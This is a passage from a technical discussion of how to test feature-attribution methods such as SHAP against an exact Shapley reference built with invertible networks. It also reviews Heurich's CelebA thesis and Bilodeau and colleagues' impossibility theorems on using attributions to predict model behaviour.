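2. Train an invertible network T on the activations E(x), and check that T⁻¹ recovers them for new images.
3. Treat each concept, and the residual, as one player. Run Kernel SHAP on G(T⁻¹(z)) to get the reference.
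4. Give the method under test G, the activations and the outputs of T, but not T⁻¹.
5. Compare the two explanations, then repeat the comparison with some concepts withheld from the method.

Withholding concepts in the last step makes the map many-to-one, as on CelebA, while the experimenter can still compute the reference.

Hiding the inverse also restricts a method more with a nonlinear network than with PCA. With eight features, a method can work out PCA's W and μ, and hence the inverse, by running the forward transform at nine points in general position. Reconstructing the inverse of a nonlinear network is much harder, provided the method can only run T and cannot read its code, which would let it undo the layers one by one.

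The reference is exact even if T separates the concepts badly, because T⁻¹ still recovers the activations. But poor separation would make the players' names less accurate. If the colour group also contained some information about the digit, its attribution would be correct for that group of numbers but misleading as a statement about colour. Dependence between the groups could also produce splices that don't correspond to realistic activations. Esser and colleagues train the groups to be independent, which should reduce both problems.

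With only three concepts (digit, colour and residual), a random answer has a root-mean-square cosine of 0.58 with the reference, so the test needs more concepts or a score that includes the size of each attribution.

In the nearest precedent, the master's thesis *Evaluation of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Heurich (2021) put a linear classifier on the final coordinates of an invertible network trained on CelebA. Moving those coordinates along the classifier's weights for "moustache" and then inverting the network gives a picture of the same face with more or less moustache. The difference between two such pictures shows where a pixel attribution should fall.

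This gives an expected region instead of a number for each feature, and Heurich judged much of the agreement by eye. One result is also partly circular. Integrated Gradients looked best when its baseline was the same face with a weaker smile, but the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between input and baseline, which here was the expected answer. The attributions would have fallen mostly on the right region even if the gradients had been uninformative.

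### Does matching a Shapley reference help predict the model?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using attributions to predict how a model's output would change if a feature changed can be no better than guessing. People often use attributions this way. For example, a loan applicant may see that income has a positive attribution and conclude that a higher income would raise the score.

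Their theorems cover every method that has the summation property and a second property they call linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

For example, a model might have one feature, with an input of 0 and a single background point at 1. The summation property then fixes the attribution at f(0) − f(1).

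| Model | Near the input | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | Rises | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| f(x) = x up to 0.5, then 2 − 3x | Rises | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| f(x) = −x | Falls | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The first two models behave identically near the input but have opposite attributions. The last two respond in opposite ways to a small increase in the feature despite having the same attribution, so we cannot tell from an attribution of 1 whether increasing the feature would raise the output.

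Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is possible for any input, any behaviour near it and any attribution value, provided the model class includes simple piecewise linear functions and some background points lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. Someone might use a rule based on an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has. The rule's worst-case success rates on models with the first behaviour and on models with the second add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves.

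The theorems also apply to the computed reference, because the component scores are the features of the composed model f(μ + Wz), which is piecewise linear if f is. So even attributions that match a Shapley reference perfectly may not reveal how the output responds to a small change in a component.

Worst-case results may not apply to models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used feature attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient sometimes did much better on tables, but no method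 did well on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a different criticism of the theorems, arguing that it is unsurprising when one number per feature fails to describe a highly nonlinear model. This understates the earlier result, since the second model in the table has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a separate impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features. A group attribution can capture a joint effect that separate numbers cannot, which is another reason to treat closely related components as one player.

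The theorems do not rule out other uses of attributions. Shapley values are one defensible way to divide up the difference between an output and the average over the background. For a linear model they also predict the effects of small changes, because dividing a component's attribution by its distance from the background mean gives the slope. This works for the log-odds in the Latent SHAP simulation, so the simulation could not have revealed a failure to predict small changes. The sparse-autoencoder results do show this failure. Steering a feature upwards tests a slope, and the probe's weights, which are slopes, predicted the direction of steering's effects better than the average SHAP values did.

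A reference test can directly measure how well attributions predict the effect of changing a component, because the inverse transform lets the experimenter change one component and run the model on the result. The experimenter can raise each component slightly in turn, note whether the output goes up or down, and count how often the tested method's attributions and the reference attributions each predict the direction. If the reference attributions are right only half the time, matching them does not help a method predict the direction.

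To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it many times on altered inputs instead of using attributions. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten features with over 90% reliability, provided the output cannot change too sharply. An exact Shapley reference with eight components and 100 background points takes a similar number of runs, 25,600. Like the Shapley reference, this approach needs the inverse transform to alter a component. For a feature such as "smiling", the experimenter would need an image editor like de Mijolla and colleagues', and would have to check that it changes only the smile.
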